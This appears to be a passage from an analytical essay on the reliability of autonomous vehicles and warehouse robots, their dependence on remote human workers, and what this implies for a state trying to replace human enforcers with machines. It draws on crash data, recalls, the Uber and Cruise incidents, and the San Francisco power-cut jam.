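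Waymo collects the data, and its researchers helped develop the method, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published one in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, a smaller gap, as one would expect, because those crashes depend largely on the other driver.

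The IIHS results varied a lot between cities. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but an increase of 4% in Austin. The study counted only 64 driverless crashes in total, so the Austin figure means very little. Waymo claims a much larger reduction in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies counted different kinds of crash, which may explain much of the difference, but the choice of human benchmark matters too. Waymo compares its San Francisco cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the human rate it uses for Phoenix.

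Average human drivers are also a fairly easy standard to beat, since some of them are drunk or tired and many drive old cars. Insurance claims allow a tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it was not fully independent, but it did not rely on police reports.

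Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars hurt far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where Waymo operates. The evidence does not cover snow, which rarely falls in those cities, or freeways, which Waymo excludes from its figures for human drivers.

Low injury rates can also hide strange mistakes that hurt nobody. By mid-2026 Waymo had issued six recalls, which for its cars mostly means software updates. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists flooded roads, stopped school buses, chains, gates, utility poles and towed vehicles among the causes. Human drivers rarely have trouble recognising a gate. The sixth recall concerned construction zones on freeways.

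### The withdrawal from freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong the following spring. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

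Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 21 May it announced that it had suspended freeway rides nationwide. It also paused all service in Atlanta while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones and flooded roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

Freeway cones are common, but the software could not handle them in combination with closed lanes and another hazard that it was trying to avoid. Cars that share software also share its mistakes, so many can fail at once from the same cause, which engineers call a correlated failure. One human driver who misreads a row of cones does not make six others misread theirs on the same day. However, Waymo put the corrected software into all its driverless cars within two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers.

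*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that Waymo changed its software and ran simulations and tests during the break. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The second suspension, in November 2026, also came after cars entered a construction zone. The cause may have been different, but the same kind of mistake had happened again after a recall, new software and two months of testing.

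This makes forecasts harder to score. Someone who predicted public driverless rides on American freeways by early 2026 would have been right in April, wrong in June, right in August and wrong again by the end of November.

### Whether other tasks share the bottleneck

Christiano thought driving was too narrow an example to show that reliability problems will delay every use of AI. He wrote that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for people, because most minutes are easy and the most important part of the job is not making mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Most jobs are different. A software engineer, for example, can write tests and reconsider the code before anyone uses it. Christiano did accept that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than outsiders expect, and he thought this would be true throughout machine learning.

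Karpathy disagreed about software. A mistake in a widely used program could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, so he expected serious programming to need its own march of nines. He is right that the damage can be huge, but programmers usually have time to look for a mistake before it does harm, while a car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres in a second. I would need much more evidence than the leaked-data example to conclude that Christiano's distinction fails.

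Christiano's distinction therefore holds up for work that people can check before they use it.

Delivery robots suggest that it also applies to some physical machines. Another reply to Christiano's post gives figures for Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver groceries along pavements and across roads. The robots had made 100,000 deliveries by August 2019 and four million by April 2023, when Waymo was fully open to the public only in Phoenix. A light machine moving at walking pace can usually stop when it can't handle a situation, and does little damage if it hits something. The person who collected the figures suspected that the company's growth had stalled, so they are evidence of what the robots could do, not of demand for them.

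The number of nines a machine needs therefore depends on how much its failures harm the people who deploy it. If they will accept a serious mistake every 1,000 miles instead of every 500,000, they can skip 2.7 nines, which would save 4.5 to 7 years at Tesla's pace.

Coercive tasks differ in the same way. Watching people is more like software engineering, because an officer can check a doubtful face match before acting on it. Guarding a gate is more like driving, with long uneventful stretches and a few moments that matter, although a guard robot can safely stand still. Dispersing a crowd is not much like either, because people in the crowd would often create difficult situations on purpose, and a machine that stopped whenever it met a situation it couldn't handle would fail at its task.

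## Technical, regulatory and commercial causes of the robotaxi delays

The long tail of rare situations made driverless cars hard to build, but robotaxi companies also had to satisfy regulators, avoid lawsuits and persuade investors that they would eventually make a profit. A repressive state can exempt its own machines from permits and lawsuits and run them at a loss. If regulatory, legal and commercial pressures caused most of the delay, robotaxis are a poor guide to automated coercion, because a ruler who didn't face those pressures could have had such machines years earlier.

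Comparing companies and regulators helps to separate the causes. A company that moves no faster under loose rules than under strict ones was probably not held back by the rules. If two companies work under the same regulator and only one has to stop, something specific to that company contributed. The explanations that owners have to give investors when they close a programme are also evidence, although owners have reasons to make the decision look wise.

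### Uber's crash in Arizona

Arizona gave developers almost complete freedom. From August 2015, the governor allowed them to run automated cars on the roads without applying for permission. The cars could run with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct them if necessary.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's data. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell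 that she was walking into the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before braking because Uber had added a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit.

Within the braking limits that Uber had set, a car at that speed needs just over 40 metres to stop, which is about two seconds of travel. The sensors first detected her more than three seconds before the car needed to start braking. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, but its engineers had not designed the software to account for them.

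Uber had also been in a hurry. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference, though later tests suggested the braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and that Arizona's agencies had collected no safety information from any developer.

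Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, a week before the governor suspended its permission. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two employees, which was more than Pennsylvania required. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software braked in time. The repair therefore took at most six months, though the engineers already knew the scene the software had to handle. A government with no fear of lawsuits could have skipped the other three months and the slow loop. It could also have resumed testing the morning after the crash, but the software would still not have been designed to handle people crossing the road.

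### Waymo under loose and strict rules

Waymo had the same freedom in Arizona but did not open a driverless service there until 2020, five years after the governor's order. A second order, in March 2018, required only a written statement from developers whose cars had nobody inside. They could file it up to 60 days after they started, and according to the NTSB, the state had no process for checking it.

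California was much stricter. It required permits, with tougher conditions for cars without an operator. By January 2019 it had approved 62 developers to test with a person in the car and only one, the leading company Waymo, to test without one. Waymo had still not used that permit when the NTSB adopted its report in November.

Waymo gave its first driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, two years after Phoenix, and opened the service to everyone in San Francisco by the end of 2024. California's rules could have delayed the first rides by up to two years and the fully open service by up to about four, but some of that delay could be due to San Francisco's dense streets, which are harder to drive.

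Outside California, the law explains very little of the robotaxi delays. Eight of the first ten areas that Waymo opened to the general public were in Arizona, Texas, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, which had all allowed driverless cars by 2019. Of these states, only Arizona had paying Waymo passengers before 2025. California ended up with more than half of Waymo's fleet.

This comparison may understate the effect of regulation, because a company worried about its strictest regulator may be careful everywhere. Waymo has not published the reasons for its pace, so outsiders cannot tell how much it was waiting for better software and how much it was waiting for money to buy cars.

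### Cruise and Waymo under the same regulators

Cruise failed, while its rival survived under the same rules. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which could not avoid hitting her too. According to engineering findings that Cruise published in January 2024, the car had correctly tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, but it misclassified its collision with her as a side impact. It therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. A map error contributed by preventing the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane.

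This was a long-tail failure, but California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because of what the company did next. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise showed or tried to show the officials a video of the dragging but never described it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing the video properly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" but found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that General Motors was also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

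Cruise paused its driving nationwide, although California's order applied only in that state, and recalled its software in November. Cruise (2024) told California's utilities commission, which was considering its own penalties, that it had offered a settlement on 5 January. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

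Waymo kept running in San Francisco while Cruise was off the road, so California's rules did not make robotaxis impossible, and the industry lost much less time than Cruise did. A state with its own fleet could have kept the cars on the road and installed the corrected software within weeks.

### Starsky, Argo and the loss of investors

Starsky Robotics, founded in 2015, had a cheaper plan than most. Its trucks drove themselves on highways, and people steered them remotely on local streets. It raised about $21 million, but a further $20 million round collapsed in November 2019. According to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*, the company could find neither new investors nor a buyer.

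In March 2020, Starsky's chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, mainly blamed timing for the company's shutdown (Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*). Trucking had been in recession for about 18 months, investors disliked the idea of a technology company that ran its own trucks, and Starsky's spending on safety did not impress them. He also thought investors had lost faith in the whole field because the promised advances in AI had not come. Starsky had run into the long tail as well, and he wrote that the cost of each further improvement kept rising.

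The investors left for commercial reasons, but those reasons depended on a technical judgement that was partly mistaken. Seltz-Axmacher reported a consensus that self-driving cars were at least ten years away, but Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix later that year. A patient government could easily have kept Starsky in business, but it would have got trucks that still needed remote drivers.

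In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, which was developing a level 4 driving system. Ford's executives explained Argo's closure in the company's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). Jim Farley, the chief executive, estimated that companies had invested over $100 billion in level 4 driving, yet "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Sensors were not yet cheap and reliable, and the software needed too much computing power for an electric car. John Lawler, the finance chief, expected a meaningful business to be at least five years away. He also said that Ford was "not capital constrained", with $32 billion in cash. Ford chose to spend on driver assistance instead, which it could sell sooner.

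Argo could not replace Ford's money. The company had already failed to attract new investors, according to DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems*, and Fortune (2022) reports that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave as well. Farley did not mention regulators when he announced the closure.

A state could have ignored the lack of profit, but it would still have needed better sensors. It might also have run short of engineers, and it is harder to make scarce specialists produce good ideas than to make factories build cars. Doug Field, who led Ford's technology development, said on the call that he worried less about capital than about how many of the world's best people he could get to work on the problem. Ford moved several hundred of Argo's staff to driver assistance.

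### Places where the law was the limit

In a few places the law clearly did stop driverless service. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Pennsylvania's vehicle code required a driver inside every car, so no company could legally run a robotaxi there. New York has required a licensed person at the wheel, which limited Waymo to testing with an employee in the driver's seat. Boston city councillors proposed a similar requirement in 2025. Neither city is among the 15 or so areas that Waymo serves, but snow may be part of the reason, since both have snowy winters and Waymo has little experience carrying passengers in snow.

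Federal law matters most for cars without steering wheels or pedals, which do not meet American safety standards. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption, but the law has long capped exempt vehicles at 2,500 a year. The cap was an obstacle for Zoox and for Cruise's planned pod-like vehicle, which GM dropped in 2024 partly because of regulatory uncertainty. It did not affect Waymo, which kept the steering wheels in its cars. Even if the cap had applied, Waymo's fleet was only about 3,800 cars after six years of driverless service, an average of well under 2,500 a year.

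China is a useful check on how much regulation delayed robotaxis, because its governments wanted them. Baidu won permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, two years after Waymo's service opened in Phoenix. By the end of October 2025, Baidu claimed 250,000 driverless rides a week. Less than four months later, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 a week. Official support evidently did not put China far ahead. But Chinese cities still restricted where the cars could go, and Baidu had to care about costs, so China does not show what a programme free of both constraints could do.

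### What a robotaxi costs

Removing the driver saves money only if the car and the people who support it cost less than the driver did. Waymo does not publish its costs, but outside estimates for its earlier cars, including sensors, run well above $100,000 each. In 2024, Baidu announced a robotaxi at about $28,000. The example below uses invented wages and car prices to show which costs matter most for a taxi that runs 16 hours a day.

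| Item | Cost per car per day |
|---|---|
| $150,000 robotaxi that lasts five years | $82 |
| $30,000 ordinary taxi that lasts five years | $16 |
| Human driver at $20 an hour | $320 |
| One support worker for every five cars, at $25 an hour | $80 |
| One support worker for every car, at $25 an hour | $400 |

The ordinary taxi costs $336 a day, including its driver. The robotaxi costs $162 if five cars share a support worker, and $482 if each car needs its own. A cheaper car helps, but whether the business can work depends on how many staff each car needs, including cleaners, mechanics and the remote workers that both Cruise and Waymo relied on.

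A taxi company also has to spend heavily in a new city before it gives its first ride. Farley listed depots, detailed maps, the fleet itself and a second fleet with human drivers for bad weather. If these cost $20 million a year, they would add $400,000 a year per car to a fleet of 50, but $20,000 to a fleet of 1,000. The company therefore has good reason to put as many cars as it can use in Los Angeles before it tries a small city, even if its software can drive in both.

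A state would have the same costs but wouldn't need to cover them with fares. The $2.7 billion that Ford wrote off on Argo would buy 18,000 cars at $150,000 each. Development is much more expensive. Only a handful of countries spend more on their armed forces in a year than the $100 billion in Farley's estimate, so most rulers would have to buy the technology from someone else.

### Dividing the delay

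| Delay | Technical cause | Regulatory cause | Commercial cause | Could an exempt state have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's five years to a driverless service in Arizona | Main cause | Almost none | Unclear | Probably not |
| Uber's nine-month halt | Software did not expect people to cross mid-block | Suspension came after Uber had stopped | Fear of another crash | About three months of it |
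| Waymo's later start in San Francisco | Harder streets | Permits | Unclear | Two years at most for first rides |
| Starsky's closure | Slow, costly improvement | None cited | Investors left; freight recession | Yes, but with remote drivers |
| Argo's closure | Sensors and computing | None cited | No profitable model | Only the lack of profit |
| Cruise's halt and closure | Car misread a collision | Suspension after poor disclosure | GM stopped paying | Most of it |
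| Waymo's slow spread to other permissive states, 2020–25 | Possible | Little | Possible | Unknown |
| No service in New York or Boston | Snow | Law or proposed law | Unclear | The legal part |

The causes in the different columns partly depend on each other. California would have had no reason to suspend Cruise if the car had stopped where it hit the woman, and Starsky's investors might have stayed if the software had improved as fast as they expected. In both cases, regulators or investors reacted to a technical failure, and their reactions lasted longer than a repair would have taken.

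An exempt state could have ignored those reactions. But unless it was willing to use a less reliable car, it would still have needed most of the five years that Waymo spent in Arizona, where hardly any rules applied. It might have saved time mostly between 2020, when Waymo opened in Phoenix, and 2025, when Waymo began to expand quickly. That is five years at most, and probably less, because Waymo spent some of that time making its cars good enough for other cities.

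## The remote workers behind machines sold as autonomous

Starsky was open about its remote drivers. Most other machines sold as autonomous also depend on people the customer never sees, but their makers reveal little about these workers. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles how often remote staff stepped in. All seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

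Some of these workers drive the machine from a distance, some advise it, some check its doubtful decisions afterwards, and some travel to it when it gets stuck. A ruler who wanted to replace human enforcers would need to know how many of these workers remained and what would happen if they stopped working.

### Remote driving

Home robots are the clearest recent case. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot. A Wall Street Journal columnist who tried it reported that a person in a virtual-reality headset had controlled everything she saw it do. 1X planned to let owners book such an operator for chores the robot could not yet do.

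Some pavement delivery robots have relied on people almost as heavily. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia guided the robots that a start-up called Kiwi used to deliver food in Berkeley. The workers sent each robot new directions every five to ten seconds. Each worker could handle up to three robots and earned less than $2 an hour.

Road vehicles rarely work this way, because a delay in the video link is dangerous at speed. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Tesla told him that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

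### Remote assistance at Cruise and Waymo

In November 2023, a month after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had frequently intervened remotely to help its cars. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, Marcus highlighted the article's figure of 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and argued that no product could make a profit if it needed remote operators so often.

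Cruise confirmed much of the report but thought the help was cheap. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, chief executive Kyle Vogt said that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. A spokesperson added that one assistant typically served 15 to 20 cars, advising them on routes but not controlling them.

Cruise was right about the cost of assistance, since an assistant shared between 15 cars costs far less per car than a driver. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* also concluded that the help did not hurt the business. The figure of 1.5 workers per car, which would cost much more, covered operations staff in general, and most of them were probably doing other jobs. Keeping one assistant on duty day and night takes about four people working 40-hour weeks, so one assistant for every 15 cars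 comes to less than 0.3 workers per car.

By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Waymo's reply to Markey. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a pool of assistants. An assistant who has passed a test for that kind of question answers, usually within seconds, and the software can use or reject the answer. The questions include whether the seats are clean and how to get around an obstacle. Waymo says that the software settles the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

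Waymo's staffing figures don't rule out Brooks's unsourced claim that remote workers step in every few miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars drove about four million miles a week, so there were at most 10.6 seconds of staff time per mile. If assistants are busy 70% of the time and a request takes 30 seconds, they could handle one request every four miles, about the rate at Cruise in 2023. The true rate for driving problems may be much lower, since assistants also deal with dirty seats, and Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen substantially.

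In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) rejects the industry's distinction between remote assistants and remote drivers and says that all robotaxis have remote drivers. That overstates what Waymo's assistants can do, because they have no steering wheel and the car can reject their suggestions. But their mistakes still matter. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, the kind of error the software was supposed to catch.

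### People who check decisions or go to the machine

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops let customers pick up goods and leave, and used cameras and sensors to work out the bill. In April 2024 the Information, a technology news site, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, and that more than 1,000 workers in India were involved. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the software and checked only a small minority of purchases, but it gave no figure that would settle the matter. It also said that nobody watched shoppers live.

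Whatever the true share was, this sort of work can wait. A backlog of unchecked purchases only delays some receipts, so a company can spread the checking over the day and do it wherever wages are low.

Remote workers in the Philippines cannot fix physical problems with a car, however. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays people around $20 to go to a stuck car and fix something minor, such as a door that a passenger left open. Tow-truck drivers use the same app. Waymo told Markey that its remote assistants are a small part of the staff who support its cars, and that it relies on hundreds of people in the cities it serves, including mechanics, electricians and depot workers.

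| Kind of work | Example | If the workers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | 1X's humanoid | The machine stops at once |
| Remote assistance | Waymo's cars | The machine may stop at the next doubtful situation |
| Checking and labelling | Amazon's shops | The machine continues, with more uncorrected mistakes |
| Going to the machine | Towing, repairs, closing doors | Stuck machines stay where they are |

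### How many operators a fleet needs

The number of people a fleet needs on duty depends on how often the machines need help and how long each request takes:

operators = machines × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ (60 × share of time busy)

The share of time that operators are busy has to be well below 1, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue would form at every small peak if operators had no spare time. The table uses 4,000 machines, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet in late 2026, with two minutes per request and operators who are busy 70% of the time.

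| Requests per machine per hour | Operators on duty | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48 | 84 |
| 1 | 190 | 21 |
| 5 | 950 | 4 |
| 15 | 2,860 | 1.4 |

At 15 requests an hour, each machine gets help half the time, and the fleet needs almost as many people as it would with remote drivers.

The average rate of requests for help is a poor guide to staffing if many machines can run into trouble at the same time. Suppose a company has hired 190 operators for 4,000 machines because each machine normally needs help once an hour, and then a flood raises that to 15 times an hour. The machines now need 60,000 answers an hour, but the operators can give only 5,700, even if they work without a pause. If each machine stops while it waits, it will soon spend about 38 of every 42 minutes in the queue, two getting help and two working.

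The machines in a fleet can therefore fail together even when each one works as designed, because they can all stop and signal for help at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added this check early on, out of caution. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

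In the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops caused by ordinary traffic or the general congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times.

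According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city staff identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already on the streets.

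The total amount of work was not very large. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken 58 hours, or 50 minutes for 70 assistants with nothing else to do. Waymo hasn't published how many were on duty that evening. But unless there were far fewer than in February, the requests must have come very close together or taken much longer than usual to answer. Only assistants who had passed the test for that kind of question could answer it, so some may have been unable to help. Each car that stopped at a junction also made it harder for the cars behind it to move, which could have led to more requests.

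The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In an article carried by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Waymo later replied to Markey that a car that loses contact can carry on safely until it finds somewhere to pull over. Many cars that evening stopped in traffic instead, though it is unknown how many of them had lost contact.

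Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Brooks thought it was partly a software problem, because the confirmation check looked to him like a debugging feature that Waymo should have removed before deploying so many cars. Both explanations are plausible. The cars could usually cross a dark junction, but Waymo had designed them to request confirmation and had not arranged for enough people to respond.

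The legal scholar Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he would call a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely or brings itself to a safe stop while it waits for a remote worker's answer. He thought the jams showed why the industry's standard needs a minimum requirement for a safe stop.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request remote help. Its product director told city supervisors that it can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. These changes should prevent a repeat of the jam, but after an earthquake the cars would need help with different questions, such as whether a cracked bridge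 is safe to cross.

### Choosing the operators for loyalty

A small remote staff would appeal to a ruler. Filling 190 seats day and night takes about 800 people, and a government could choose them much more carefully than it can choose tens of thousands of police. It could recruit from the ruling party or the president's home region, or hire foreigners with no ties to the crowd. Half of Waymo's assistants already work on another continent, and pilots of armed drones often work far from the people they watch.

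The systems companies use to manage their assistants would make refusal harder. When a Waymo assistant logs out, the software passes the work to someone else, and if a whole site fails, another takes over. Waymo logs every interaction, bans personal phones from the operations floor, and measures how quickly and accurately each assistant answers. These measures are meant for safety and security, but a government could use the same records to find people who were refusing or stalling. The soldiers at South Korea's National Assembly could hold back while appearing to obey, which would be harder for an operator whose every answer is timed. Assistants who each see one camera view for a few seconds may not realise what the whole operation is doing.

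But each operator matters more than a single police officer does. If operators who normally take two minutes over a request started taking four, the fleet would need twice as many of them. During a crisis, supervisors might struggle to tell whether someone was slow on purpose or overwhelmed. A small group is also easier to attack or win over. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* reports Markey's warning that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That exaggerates what Waymo's assistants can do, though it would be a real danger in a fleet of remotely driven machines. Even at Waymo, plotters or strikers who took over the centre could leave many cars without help.

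Communications are another weakness. Governments sometimes shut down mobile networks to stop protesters from organising, but this would also cut off their own machines unless the machines used a separate network. That network would need its own power supply and engineers, who could also refuse to work.

The biggest difficulty is that an uprising would cause a surge in requests. Smoke, barricades and people surrounding the machines would confuse many of them at once, and some protesters would confuse them on purpose. Waymo could respond to its surge by suspending service, but a ruler who withdrew the machines would give up control of the streets. If requests rose to 15 an hour, the usual 190 operators could properly support only about 270 of the 4,000 machines. Supporting all of them day and night would take about 12,000 people. The government would have to train these people beforehand, as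 even Cruise's assistants had at least two weeks of training. It would also be much harder to find 12,000 loyalists than 800.

A ruler could instead do what Waymo did and let the machines act without a remote worker's approval. That would reduce both the workers' overload and their opportunities to refuse. Waymo had good reason to trust its cars, because they had already crossed thousands of dark junctions. A government would have no comparable record of its machines confronting crowds, so it would have to accept whatever mistakes they made.

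## Robots in warehouses and homes

Robots have improved much more slowly at handling things than at moving around. A robotaxi has to move through a city without touching anything, but many other jobs, from packing a parcel to arresting someone, require a machine to take hold of something and control it. Amazon's warehouses show the gap well, because the company has spent over a decade trying to automate both kinds of work in the same buildings.

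### Moving shelves

In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for the robot maker Kiva Systems, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, warehouse workers walked the aisles to collect each product. Kiva's low, wheeled robots slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker who stays in one place. The robots steer by markers on the floor, the shelves come in standard shapes, and people stay out of the area where the robots drive.

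These robots spread quickly. The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025) reports that Amazon announced its millionth robot at the end of June 2025. A million robots in 13 years is an average of about 77,000 a year, roughly 20 times Waymo's whole fleet. Most of Amazon's machines move shelves, carts or parcels. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) describes a newer model, Proteus, that can drive among people, and traffic software that Amazon says has cut the fleet's travel time by 10%.

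The robots brought the shelves to workers, who still did most of the work from there. In 2025 Amazon's workers were placing products onto shelves by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

### Picking up products

Amazon held a public competition to test how well robots could pick products off shelves. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first contest, held in Seattle in 2015. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 products off a shelf without human help. The teams knew in advance which 25 products the organisers might use.

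The 26 teams picked 36 of a possible 312 products, and about half the teams scored zero. The winning robot, from Berlin, picked ten products correctly and one incorrectly, at a rate of 30 an hour. Small differences between copies of the same product caused trouble. For example, some of the rubber ducks came in plastic bags and some did not, which greatly affected how well robots could recognise them. Most sensors failed on a pencil holder made of black wire mesh.

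The robot that won the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge picked about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The paper cautioned that picking varied objects from cluttered spaces "remains an open problem", although extrapolating from the 2015 winner's speed would have had robots matching people by about 2018. *Cartman* (2017) reports that the 2017 winner still could not grasp a mesh cup lying on its side.

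In 2019 Scott Anderson, who ran robotics for Amazon's warehouses, was much more cautious, saying that technology was at least ten years away from fully automating a single order (Bose 2019, *Amazon dismisses idea automation will eliminate all its warehouse jobs soon*). He had a reason to sound cautious, since Gizmodo describes his press tour as an attempt to answer criticism of working conditions. His forecast runs to 2029 and has been right so far.

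### Amazon's stowing robot

The best public evidence of what warehouse robots can now do comes from Amazon's own engineers. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts products into crowded fabric bins with elastic bands across the front that hold their contents in. One arm pulls the bands aside with a hook. Another holds the product between two paddles, pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin aluminium plank, then feeds the product in with small conveyor belts built into the paddles.

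People watched and classified the robot's 100,000 most recent attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Product in the bin, with no fault | 85.9% |
| Robot failed but kept hold of the product and could try again | 9.3% |
| Something fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| Something broke or got damaged | 0.2% |
| Other fault, such as a product sticking out of the bin | 0.8% |

The robot stowed 224 products an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. In a separate test, software that learned which attempts were likely to succeed raised the robot's rate by about 7%, which would close most of the gap. This is impressive progress in the ten years since the first Picking Challenge, though stowing and picking are different tasks.

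However, the rates in the table work out to about one fault every five minutes for each robot, and a person has to deal with the consequences. If the robot did all 14 billion stows at its current damage rate, it would damage about 40 million products a year. Hudson and colleagues don't give the human rate, so we can't tell from this how much worse the robot is, but they say damage must be very rare for the system to make commercial sense.

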